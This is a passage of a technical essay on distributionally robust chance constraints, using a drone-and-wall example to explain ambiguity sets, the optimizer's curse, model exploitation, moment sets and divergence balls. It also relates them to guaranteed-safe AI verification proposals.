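# Distributionally robust chance constraints against errors in a world model

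## What does it mean for a harm bound to hold for every distribution in a set?

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the probability of harm to stay within a limit under every probability distribution in a chosen set. The idea comes from mathematical optimization, the search for the best plan among those that meet stated requirements. It suits a planner who does not fully trust their model of the world.

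Here, a world model is a mathematical description that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of an action or policy. The harm event is the set of outcomes that the safety specification forbids. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) gives the example of an electricity utility, for which the harm event would be a peak in demand that the available generators cannot meet.

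### A cap under one model

An ordinary chance constraint caps the probability of the harm event as one model computes it:

P̂(harm | x) ≤ ε

Here x is the plan and ε is the risk cap, the largest permitted probability of harm. P̂ is the nominal distribution, the single distribution we get from the estimated world model or the data. Risk-averse planners typically choose a cap of 0.05 or less. They accept some risk because safety in every possible outcome could cost too much or be impossible, as *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) points out.

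Suppose a drone has to fly past a wall, and its plan is a single number, the safety margin m, which is its distance from the wall in metres. A gust then pushes the drone Z metres towards the wall, and harm occurs if Z reaches m. Under the model, Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Capping the probability of harm at 1% then requires a margin of about 2.33 metres, because Z exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. A wider detour takes longer and earns less reward, so an optimizer will choose exactly that margin.

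Suppose the real standard deviation is 1.5. A margin of 2.33 is then only 1.55 standard deviations wide, and the true probability of harm is about 6%, six times the cap. The constraint still holds exactly in the model, so nothing in the calculation of P̂ reveals the violation.

### Uncertainty about the odds themselves

The drone's planner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Its model assigns probabilities to the size of the next gust, but not to whether the standard deviation is 1 or 1.5. Economists have separated these two kinds since 1921, when Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished outcomes with known probabilities from outcomes whose probabilities are partly or wholly unknown. Uncertainty about which probabilities are right is often called Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

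Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the philosophical side of the subject to this distinction. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which people may bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one whose mix of red and blue they do not know. Many prefer the known urn, even where the unknown one could offer equal or better odds. Ordinary expected utility theory does not easily explain this preference, but Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 maxmin theory accommodates it. In their theory, the decision-maker holds a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its expected utility under the least favourable one.

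A distributionally robust chance constraint applies the same rule to harm. In place of P̂ alone, the planner writes down an ambiguity set 𝒫, the set of distributions for all of which the risk cap must hold:

sup over P in 𝒫 of P(harm | x) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the worst-case harm probability. "Sup" stands for supremum, which is the largest harm probability across the set if there is one, and otherwise the smallest number that none of them exceeds. The set might contain every distribution with a certain mean and variance, every distribution within some distance of P̂, or a handful of rival theories.

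For the drone, let 𝒫 contain every normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5. At any positive margin, the widest distribution gives the highest probability of harm, so the margin must be 1.5 × 2.33, or about 3.49. If the true standard deviation is 1, the probability of harm is about 0.02%, and the drone has flown more than a metre wider than it needed to. Performance lost by guarding against distributions other than the true one is called conservatism.

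In this example, a single pessimistic model with standard deviation 1.5 would have given the same result as the whole set, because the hazard is only on one side. If the drone instead flies between two walls, and the set includes both winds that tend to blow left and winds that tend to blow right, the worst distribution for a plan close to the left wall is harmless for a plan close to the right wall. Because the worst case depends on which plan is chosen, no single model fixed in advance can replace it.

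If the true distribution P\* belongs to 𝒫, then P\*(harm | x) cannot exceed the supremum over 𝒫, which is at most ε. The condition that P\* lies in 𝒫 is called coverage, and the guarantee depends on it. If the true standard deviation is 2, which is outside the set, the margin of 3.49 leaves a harm probability of about 4%. Coverage is sufficient for the bound to hold but not necessary. A true standard deviation of 0.5 is also outside the set, yet the bound still holds.

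*Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information* (Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues, 2015) calls this the pessimistic form and contrasts it with an optimistic form, in which the cap needs to hold for at least one distribution in the set. If the set contains the true distribution, every plan that passes the pessimistic test is truly within the cap, while the optimistic test accepts every plan that is truly within the cap and possibly some that exceed it. The optimistic form is useful in statistics and machine learning when the task is to find a distribution that could plausibly have produced the data. It would be perverse as a safety requirement because the drone's planner could go back to a margin of 2.33 by using the most favorable distribution in the set.

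### Two neighbouring approaches

A planner who doubts the model could instead average over the alternatives. Suppose the planner gives 90% credence to a standard deviation of 1 and 10% to a standard deviation of 1.5. The averaged harm probability at margin m is 0.9 times the probability under the narrow distribution plus 0.1 times the probability under the wide one, and keeping that average to at most 1% requires a margin of about 2.52. Averaging combines the alternatives into one distribution, so the result is an ordinary chance constraint with a better-informed P̂.

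Whether that is good enough depends on what the weights describe. If the drones fly at many sites, one in ten of which is gustier, harm will occur on 1% of flights overall, and the average describes the risk accurately. But if there is one site with one unknown standard deviation, the 10% is the planner's probability that the site is gustier. If it is, every flight there carries a risk of 4.7%, with no flights at calmer sites to bring the average down. A cap that holds for every member of the set also holds for every weighted average of them, so the robust version protects the planner whichever weights are right. However, it ignores evidence that some members are far more plausible than others, except where the planner has used that evidence to choose the set.

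Robust optimization, by contrast, uses no probabilities. The planner lists the outcomes to guard against and forbids harm in all of them, an approach Kuhn and colleagues date to Allen Soyster's work of 1973. A normal distribution allows gusts of any size, so no finite margin is safe against all of them, and the planner has to cut the list somewhere. If the list stops at gusts of 4 metres, the margin must be just above 4. Kuhn and colleagues note that the method can be too conservative for practical use because it treats all listed outcomes equally and considers only the worst. It can also be not conservative enough. If the list stops at 3 metres and the true standard deviation is 1.5, the probability of harm is about 2.3%, but the method cannot account for this risk because it assigns no probability to outcomes off the list.

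| Requirement | Margin m | Harm probability if the standard deviation is 1 | Harm probability if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cap under the nominal distribution | 2.33 | 1% | 6% |
| 1% cap on a 90/10 average | 2.52 | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 1% cap for every standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 | 3.49 | 0.02% | 1% |
| No harm from any gust up to 4 metres | just above 4 | 0.003% | 0.4% |

### Origins

Chance constraints began with work by Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds on scheduling heating oil production, where weather and demand are uncertain, storage is limited and the producer must maintain minimum supplies. They published the mathematical model in 1958 as *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Charnes and Cooper followed it in 1959 with *Chance-Constrained Programming*, on planning over time under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing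 under Chance Constraints* (1963), they described a method that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits", and studied when a planner can convert such a problem into one with no random elements.

Work on unknown distributions started separately at the same time. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. He maximized expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance, but did not cap the probability of a bad event.

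The two lines of research met in the 2000s in work on ambiguous chance constraints. Emre Erdoğan and Garud Iyengar used the set of all distributions within a certain distance of a nominal one. Hanasusanto and colleagues describe their approximation as drawing samples from the nominal distribution and enforcing safety at every point close to any sample. Giuseppe Calafiore and Laurent El Ghaoui instead built sets from partial knowledge, such as bounds on a distribution's moments or the symmetry of its shape. Both papers appeared in 2006, as did Nemirovski and Shapiro's, which treats the case where several independent disturbances each have an uncertain distribution. Nemirovski and Shapiro say they learned only after writing their first draft that an earlier paper by János Pintér already contained much of their construction, including the ambiguous form.

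### Guaranteed-safe AI

The same question arises in AI safety proposals to let an AI system act only when a proof or a bound shows that its actions are safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The paper defines it as holding "with respect to the world model".

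A certificate that P̂(harm | x) is at most 1% is a theorem about the model P̂. A verifier could prove, with every step machine-checked, that the drone's margin of 2.33 meets its cap under P̂, and the drone would still face a 6% risk if the winds were stronger than P̂ assumes. Reducing that gap requires a model that matches the world more closely, or a proof that also covers models that do, rather than better proof technology.

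The framework allows the second option. In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next; a model that returns a single distribution is a special case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest that the model specify a class of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification for each one, which is the "for every distribution" requirement. The definition does not determine how to choose the set or how large to make it, and they call a satisfactory treatment of Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty together a key challenge.

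In the older literature, operations researchers usually assume that the random quantity is exogenous, like the gust, which blows the same whatever the drone does. But an AI system's actions can change the behaviour of the people and markets around it, so a set that contains the true distribution under one policy may not contain it under another.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. They argue that the model can include its own uncertainty, that every safety method rests on assumptions that might be false, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The last argument is the weakest here, because a model can be good enough to plan with and still be wrong by a factor of six about an event to which it assigns a 1% probability. Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a simple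 correction. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that guarantee falls to about 90% after a hundred steps. But the correction needs a reliable figure for how often the model is wrong, which a planner under Knightian uncertainty doesn't have.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, is paying for tools of this kind. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann asks for a modelling framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" and lists the move from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one of the frontiers to push. Since 2024, the programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools and now starts with cybersecurity,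 but it still aims for guarantees relative to a formal model.

Ammann gives an example of a specification that caps the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. If this means capping the harm a plan adds, the verifier has to calculate the difference between acting and doing nothing within each model, then take the largest difference. Suppose the plan causes harm with probability 5% under both of two candidate models, while doing nothing causes harm with probability 0 under the first and 5% under the second. Subtracting the worst case for doing nothing from the worst case for the plan gives an added risk of zero, but the plan adds 5 percentage points under the first model.

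The thesis also calls for run-time checks that compare incoming observations with the model. Such a check would work well for the drone, since thirty recorded gusts would usually be enough to tell a standard deviation of 1.5 from one of 1. But if the model were wrong only about the strongest 1% of gusts, thirty observations would probably include none of them.

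## How does an optimizer exploit model error, and what does a worst-case bound stop?

Model exploitation occurs when an optimizer selects a policy because model errors make it look better than it is. Under a chance constraint, which caps the probability of harm, this happens in two steps. The optimizer first moves towards policies near the cap, because accepting more risk usually allows a higher reward. Among those policies, it then favours the ones whose risk the model underestimates, because they satisfy the constraint in the model while earning the reward of a riskier policy.

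Suppose the drone can take route A or route B, each past its own wall. The model gives the gusts a standard deviation of 0.8 on A and 1.2 on B, but the true values are the reverse. Under the model, a 1% cap requires a margin of 1.86 metres on A and 2.79 on B. If the routes are otherwise alike, the optimizer picks A because its detour is narrower, and the true probability of harm there is about 6%, compared with 0.02% on B. The two errors cancel, so a check of the model's average accuracy would not reveal them, but the drone only flies the route where the model is too optimistic. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of how systems that plan with learned models fail, similarly notes that good calibration on average (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) does not prove good calibration on the plans that a planner selects.

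### Selection by luck

Even unbiased estimates can mislead an optimizer. Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, each with a true harm probability of 2%, and a cap of 1%. It tests each plan on 300 independent runs of a perfectly accurate simulator and accepts the plan if three runs or fewer cause harm. A plan with a 2% risk causes harm in six runs on average, but has about a 15% chance of causing harm in three or fewer. About 150 plans therefore pass, with an average of 2.5 harmful runs and an estimated risk of about 0.8%, although the true risk of each is twice the cap. The optimizer then picks the most rewarding of these plans.

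Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect for decisions in general. The chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85.

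Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short proof for expected losses. Harm probability is a special case, with a loss of 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. If P̂ is an unbiased estimate of the true distribution P\*, then

E[ min over x of P̂(harm | x) ] ≤ min over x of E[ P̂(harm | x) ] = min over x of P\*(harm | x)

The inequality holds because the minimum on the left can fall on a different plan for each dataset, wherever the errors are most favourable.

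The example of the thousand plans is slightly different, because its planner maximizes reward and uses estimated harm only to rule out plans. Kim and Jang (2026) show in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* that the curse applies to constraints too. They study how to choose a treatment or maintenance schedule under a budget, and point out that admitting only schedules whose estimated cost fits the budget favours those with underestimated costs.

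More runs help. With 3,000 runs per plan and a limit of 30 failures, the chance that any of the thousand plans passes is about 1%, though plans just over the cap are harder to screen out than plans at twice the cap. More data also makes the typical disappointment smaller, but *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows.

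### Errors that more runs do not reveal

If the simulator is wrong, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Three million simulated flights at the drone's original margin of 2.33 metres would put the failure rate very close to 1%, however strong the real gusts are.

*Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) distinguishes the error caused by running a simulator a limited number of times from the error in its input distributions, and gives a measure of whether more computation would reduce the total error. Real data can improve the input distributions. But if the planner fits a normal distribution to gusts that are extreme more often than any normal distribution allows, the misfit is a structural error that recording more gusts will not remove.

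Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens when a planner searches harder against a flawed model. They used published world models, neural networks that predict where a sequence of actions will lead. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal. In each round, the planner sampled 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, then sampled around those in the next round. Over 148 problems, the success rate of its plan peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. After 30 rounds, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and its predicted cost barely helped to tell the failures from the successes.

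Tian and colleagues traced these failures to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, which planning could not correct. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier point, and the other six lost 8% or less.

Those planners pursued a goal without a harm cap. Adding a safety constraint does not remove the problem if the planner checks it in the same model. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) imposes a learned safety condition at every step of a plan, but notes that the planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment". Younger also warns that optimizers move toward inputs where the model has "hallucinated large returns or complete safety".

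### Can an imperfect model be safe to optimize against?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), published in May, treats this as a question about rankings. Let J be the expected total reward of a policy, with rewards at each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) under T, and J(π′) > J(π) under T′

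If T is the world and T′ is the planner's model, the planner prefers policy π′ even though policy π is better in the world. The results don't cover pairs of models that rank all policies identically, or models under which every policy has the same value.

Every remaining pair is exploitable if the planner may use non-stationary policies, whose rules can change from one time step to the next. The same is true for stationary policies, as long as the set of allowed policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The two values cannot rise in the same directions everywhere, because the two models would then rank all policies alike, and the theorem has already excluded that case. Some small change of policy therefore raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed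 pair. Restricting the planner to near-optimal policies does not prevent this, because the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best also contains an open set.

Two models can rank policies differently without reversing the order of any pair, for instance when one model treats as equal two policies that the other separates. For finite lists of policies, the paper leaves open when such harmless disagreements exist. It gives an example with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so neither exploitation nor harmless disagreement can occur. When the error is in the reward function instead of the model, harmless disagreements exist for almost any finite list.

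A relaxed definition ignores small reversals. It counts a reversal only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than a tolerance τ. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let d be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, over all current states and actions. No reversal larger than τ is possible if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

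H = ½ [ 1 + τ + √( (1 − τ)² + 4τ/d ) ]

The proof first bounds how far the two models can disagree about the value of any one policy. A reversal larger than τ requires two disagreements totaling more than 2τ, so none can occur while each is at most τ. With a tolerance τ of 1, the most a single step can earn, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√d steps, where d is the model's error. An error of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01% gives 101, so reducing the error a hundredfold extends the horizon only about ninefold.

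These results assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that both models share a reward function and starting distribution. They show only that a reversed pair exists. The reversal could be tiny, and a given optimizer might never find the pair. In a follow-up paper, *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) call exploitation "essentially unavoidable" for imperfect models but add that in practice it is concentrated where a lack of data makes the model most uncertain.

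The definition concerns expected value, whereas a harm cap limits the probability of harm. Suppose a model gives half the true harm probability for every plan. It ranks all plans correctly by risk, so it is unexploitable on that measure, but plans with a true risk of 2% will pass a 1% cap. A model that swaps the risks of two plans at 0.1% and 0.2% ranks them in the wrong order, but both are still under the cap. To enforce a cap, the planner needs an upper bound on the harm probability itself that holds for whichever plan the optimizer picks.

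### Why coverage protects every plan at once

Under coverage, the supremum is taken over a set of distributions that includes P\*, so every plan that passes the robust constraint has a true harm probability of at most ε. The optimizer always chooses a passing plan, so this bound holds for its choice regardless of how many plans it compared or what it was maximizing.

Suppose the set allows any standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2 on either of the drone's two routes. Both routes then need a margin of 2.79 metres, so A loses its false advantage. The true risk is 1% on A and 0.02% on B.

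When the plan affects the probabilities of outcomes, P\* must be the true rule that assigns an outcome distribution to each plan. Coverage must hold for the plan the optimizer chooses, even if nobody has tried it.

A planner who builds the set from data can usually claim only that it contains the true distribution with some probability, say 95%. With at least that probability, all passing plans meet the cap simultaneously, even though the optimizer chose among them using the same data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives a guarantee of this form for the expected loss of the chosen decision, provided that the set is large enough, a condition discussed in a later section.

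Testing plans one by one gives no such protection, so the planner has to correct for the number of plans. A theorem in *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (2019) shows how large the correction is when the planner accepts only plans with no failures at all. To keep the chance of accepting any unsafe plan below β, the number of runs N must satisfy

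N ≥ (1/ε) × [ ln(1/β) + ln K ]

where K is the number of unsafe plans among the candidates. With a 1% cap and β at 5%, one unsafe plan requires 300 runs and a thousand require 991. The logarithm keeps the correction modest, but the formula needs a finite K. The drone's margin can take infinitely many values, and a set of standard deviations that includes the true one covers them all without any count.

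Considering more plans can still weaken the guarantee, because the coverage requirement can apply to every plan. Kim and Jang's guarantee is equivalent to putting a separate ambiguity set around each plan's estimated cost distribution and requiring all the sets to contain the true distributions at once. In their example, with data from 349 people, 17 candidate plans and 95% confidence, each set needs a radius of about 0.10. A plan that passes with an estimated 20% chance of exceeding its budget is therefore guaranteed only to keep that chance below about 30%. The radius grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The planner avoids this growth only where a single set covers the source of uncertainty for every plan, as it does for a gust that is unaffected by the drone's actions.

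### What the bound leaves open

Unless something else limits the plan, the optimizer will still choose one whose worst-case harm probability is exactly the permitted 1%. If the true distribution is the worst one in the set, the real risk will also be 1%, or about ten expected collisions in 1,000 such flights. The optimizer can also still exploit model errors inside the set. If the set is very cautious about some plans and barely wide enough for others, the barely covered plans will look better, and the chosen plan's real risk will tend to be closer to the cap than that of a typical plan that meets the constraint.

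The constraint covers only harm, so the actual reward can still be lower than predicted. If the planner computes expected reward from P̂ alone, the optimizer's curse applies in full to that estimate. *Towards Safe World Models* also distinguishes hazards that the model underestimates from hazards that the specification omits. Widening the ambiguity set can help with an underestimated hazard, but not with an outcome that the harm event leaves out.

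If coverage fails, the proof gives no bound, and the risk again depends on how hard the optimizer searches. Suppose the drone has 100 routes, and the range from 0.8 to 1.2 contains the true standard deviation for 99 of them. The last route crosses open ground, which makes it the shortest but also raises its true standard deviation to 1.6. A route picked at random would be within the risk cap 99 times in 100. But the optimizer always picks the shortest route, which has a true risk of about 4% with a margin of 2.79 metres.

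## What do moment sets and divergence balls guarantee?

The drone's ambiguity sets have so far contained only normal distributions, so they covered errors in how widely the gusts vary but not in the shape of their distribution. A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, whatever its shape. A divergence ball contains every distribution within a certain distance of the nominal one, where the distance measures how differently the two assign probability to the same outcomes.

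### Known mean and variance

Suppose the planner knows only that the gust Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To bound the probability that Z reaches the margin m, take any positive number t. Whenever Z is at least m, the ratio (Z + t)/(m + t) is at least 1, and so is its square. In all other cases the square is at least 0. The probability of harm therefore cannot exceed the average of the square:

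P(Z ≥ m) ≤ E[(Z + t)²] / (m + t)² = (1 + t²) / (m + t)²

This holds for every positive t, and t = 1/m makes the right-hand side smallest:

P(Z ≥ m) ≤ 1 / (1 + m²)

This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. Setting the right-hand side equal to the risk cap ε gives a margin of √((1−ε)/ε) standard deviations. At a 1% cap, the margin is 9.95 metres, more than four times the 2.33 metres that a normal distribution requires.

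No smaller margin is enough, because one distribution in the set attains the bound. It gives a gust of 9.95 metres with probability 1% and a gust of −0.10 metres with probability 99%, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Under a similar two-point distribution, a drone with the original margin of 2.33 metres would hit the wall 16% of the time. For a drone midway between two walls, the two-sided Chebyshev inequality requires 10 metres on each side. Kuhn and colleagues give the distribution that attains this bound, which here puts the drone at each wall with probability 0.5% and exactly in the middle with probability 99%.

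The set includes such distributions because they have the right mean and variance, even though real wind does not behave like this. The guarantee therefore covers a very wide range of shapes, but it requires a very large margin. If the gusts are normal, the probability of harm with a margin of 9.95 metres is about 10⁻²³. The guarantee also holds only if the two moments are correct. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, the worst distribution causes harm 2.2% of the time at that margin.

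For a single linear constraint, the moment set also limits the average loss in the worst ε fraction of cases, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Küçükyavuz and Jiang report a result by Zymler and colleagues that capping the worst-case harm probability over this set is then the same as capping the worst-case CVaR. With a margin of 9.95 metres, the strongest 1% of gusts therefore average no more than 9.95 metres under any distribution in the set.

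### Several random quantities

Most plans depend on more than one random quantity. Let ξ be a vector of them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. Let x be the weights that the planner chooses, and suppose harm occurs when the weighted total ξᵀx exceeds a limit b. The total has mean μᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), so Cantelli's inequality gives

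μᵀx + √((1−ε)/ε) · √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b

Laurent El Ghaoui, Maksim Oks and François Oustry showed in 2003 that this condition is equivalent to the robust chance constraint, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui found the same result. The condition is a second-order cone constraint, which is convex and which standard software handles efficiently. If ξ were known to be normal, the formula would be the same with 2.33 in place of 9.95. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Madani, Lisser and Toffano, 2026) extends the result to problems with complex variables and applies it to beamforming in signal processing. Handling several constraints at once is much harder, as a later section explains.

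### When the moments are estimates

In practice the planner has to estimate the mean and variance. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a set in 2010 that allows for errors in both. For a single gust with an estimated mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, it contains every distribution that satisfies

(E[Z])² ≤ γ₁ and E[Z²] ≤ γ₂

With γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 2.25, the mean may be off by up to 0.1 metres, and the set includes the normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5. The required margin rises to about 15 metres. Delage and Ye also showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ from independent samples so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

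That choice is hardest when rare events dominate the variance, which is also the situation that makes the large margin necessary. In the two-point distribution above, the 1% of gusts that are large account for 99% of the variance. A planner who records 100 gusts has a 37% chance of seeing no large ones, and would then estimate the variance as zero.

### What assumptions about shape gain

The planner can shrink the moment set by adding assumptions about the distribution's shape. The table shows the margins for mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formulas hold for small caps, including 1%.

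| Further assumption | Margin formula | Margin at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | √((1−ε)/ε) | 9.95 |
| Symmetric about the mean | √(1/(2ε)) | 7.07 |
| Single peak | √(4/(9ε) − 1) | 6.59 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | √(2/(9ε)) | 4.71 |
| Normal | normal quantile | 2.33 |

Requiring the distribution to have a single peak rules out a separate concentration of probability at the wall. The worst remaining distribution puts 97% of its probability at −0.15 metres and spreads the other 3% evenly from there to about 10 metres, which places 1% of the total probability beyond the margin.

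Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe how Li and colleagues tested this assumption by scheduling generators on a standard 30-node power grid with two wind farms. Assuming that the distribution of wind forecast errors had a single peak lowered the cost of the schedule for every mean error they tried. They then loosened the assumption by gradually raising a parameter α from 1. The saving shrank slowly and disappeared only when α exceeded 10,000, so even a weak assumption about shape can be valuable.

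But every such assumption gives the optimizer another way to exploit an error. If the wind blows towards the wall on some days and away from it on others, the true distribution of gusts may have two peaks, which would put it outside the set.

A set of mixtures allows for that. Lasserre and Weisser (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Polynomial Chance-Constraints under Mixture Ambiguity Sets*, start from a family such as the normal distributions with means and standard deviations in given ranges, and include every weighted mixture of its members. They note that moment sets can be too conservative even when the moments are known exactly. For the drone, mixing normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations from 1 to 1.5 leaves the margin at 3.49 metres, because a cap that holds for every member also holds for every weighted average of them.

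### Why more data does not shrink a moment set

Suppose the planner records a million gusts and they look normal. The estimates of the mean and variance are almost exact, and the records rule out a wind that blows at −0.10 metres 99% of the time. The moment set still contains that distribution, so the margin is still 9.95 metres. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, count this as a basic defect of moment sets. More data can remove the uncertainty about the moments, but nothing else in the data affects the set.

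A ball around an estimated distribution does not have this limitation. As the estimate improves, the planner can reduce the radius, and the constraint approaches an ordinary chance constraint under the true distribution.

### Divergence balls and the lowered cap

Let p and p̂ be the probability densities of P and P̂, and let δ be the radius. Three distances are common.

| Ball | Distance of P from P̂ | Equation for the lowered cap ε′ |
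|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any one event | ε′ = ε − δ |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | ∫ p ln(p/p̂) | ε ln(ε/ε′) + (1−ε) ln((1−ε)/(1−ε′)) = δ |
| Chi-squared | ∫ (p − p̂)²/p̂ | (ε − ε′)² = δ ε′(1−ε′) |

The last column reflects the fact that, for these balls, a robust chance constraint is equivalent to an ordinary one under P̂ with a lower cap on the probability of harm. To see why, let q be the probability that some plan causes harm under P̂, and let r be the probability that it does under another distribution P. Sorting outcomes into two groups, harm and no harm, cannot increase the divergence between P and P̂. So that divergence is at least as large as the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability r and one that lands heads with probability q.

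One distribution achieves exactly that distance. It multiplies the probability of every harmful outcome by r/q and of every other outcome by (1−r)/(1−q), which leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged. The worst-case harm probability is therefore the largest r for which coins with probabilities r and q are within δ of each other. This worst case depends on the plan only through q and rises with q, so requiring it to be at most ε is the same as requiring q to be at most some smaller number ε′.

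Hu and Hong (2013) proved this for KL balls in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and Ruiwei Jiang and Yongpei Guan proved it for divergences more generally. The robust problem is then almost as easy as the ordinary one, because the only extra work is calculating ε′ (*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, 2020).

The simplest case is a total variation ball of radius δ. No event can gain more than δ in probability, and some distribution in the ball shifts exactly that much from safe outcomes to harmful ones. A radius of 0.5% covers a world that follows the model on 99.5% of flights and behaves in any way on the rest. The cap on the probability of harm under the model then falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the drone's margin rises to 2.58 metres. Once the radius reaches 1%, no finite margin is enough.

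For a KL ball of radius 0.01, solving the equation in the table lowers a 1% cap to about 0.16% and raises the margin to about 2.95 metres. The ball includes mean-0 normal distributions with standard deviations above 1 only up to about 1.10. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, which is outside the ball, the probability of harm at 2.95 metres is about 2.5%.

The planner needs a radius of 0.22 to include that distribution. This lowers the cap to about one in a trillion and raises the margin to 7.0 metres, twice the 3.49 metres that were enough when the set contained only normal distributions. The margin is larger because a ball wide enough to allow moderately stronger gusts at every size also contains distributions that match the model almost everywhere and put all the permitted divergence into the harm event.

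### The model still ranks the plans

Hu and Hong also show that the plan with the lowest harm probability under P̂ has the lowest worst-case harm probability over a KL ball. This follows from the derivation above, since the worst case rises with q and depends on the plan only through q. A divergence ball therefore adds caution but does not correct errors in how the model ranks plans by risk.

In the two-route example from the previous section, the model gives the gusts standard deviations of 0.8 on A and 1.2 on B, but the true values are the reverse. With a KL ball of radius 0.01 around each route's distribution, the margins become 2.36 metres on A and 3.54 on B. The optimizer still picks A, where the true risk falls from about 6% to 2.5% but remains over the cap.

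### Thin tails in the nominal distribution

If the true distribution P is normal with standard deviation 1.5 and the model P̂ is normal with standard deviation 1, no chi-squared ball around P̂ contains P, however large its radius. The integral of (p − p̂)²/p̂ is infinite because p̂ shrinks so much faster than p for large gusts.

The remedy is to center the ball on a distribution with heavier tails. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, favour a set that limits the likelihood ratio. It contains every P under which each event is at most M times as likely as under P̂. The worst-case harm probability is then at most M times q, so the lowered cap is ε/M. Suppose the drone's planner uses a nominal standard deviation of 1.5 and sets M to 1.5. The set contains every normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation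 from 1 to 1.5, and many non-normal ones. The cap falls to 0.67% and the margin is 3.71 metres, slightly more than 3.49 metres.

Heinlein and colleagues compared the sets on 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each type of set, they chose the nominal distribution, also normal, that gave the smallest set containing all 25. A 1% cap then fell to 0.49% for the likelihood-ratio set, 0.03% for the chi-squared ball and effectively zero for the KL and total variation balls.

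The caps alone exaggerate the likelihood-ratio set's advantage, because its nominal distribution was also the widest, with a standard deviation of 2.03, compared with 1.75 for chi-squared and 1.59 for KL. A drone facing these winds would need a margin of about 5.4 metres with the likelihood-ratio set, 6.1 with chi-squared and 10.5 with KL, while no margin would be enough with total variation.

### Events with zero probability under the model

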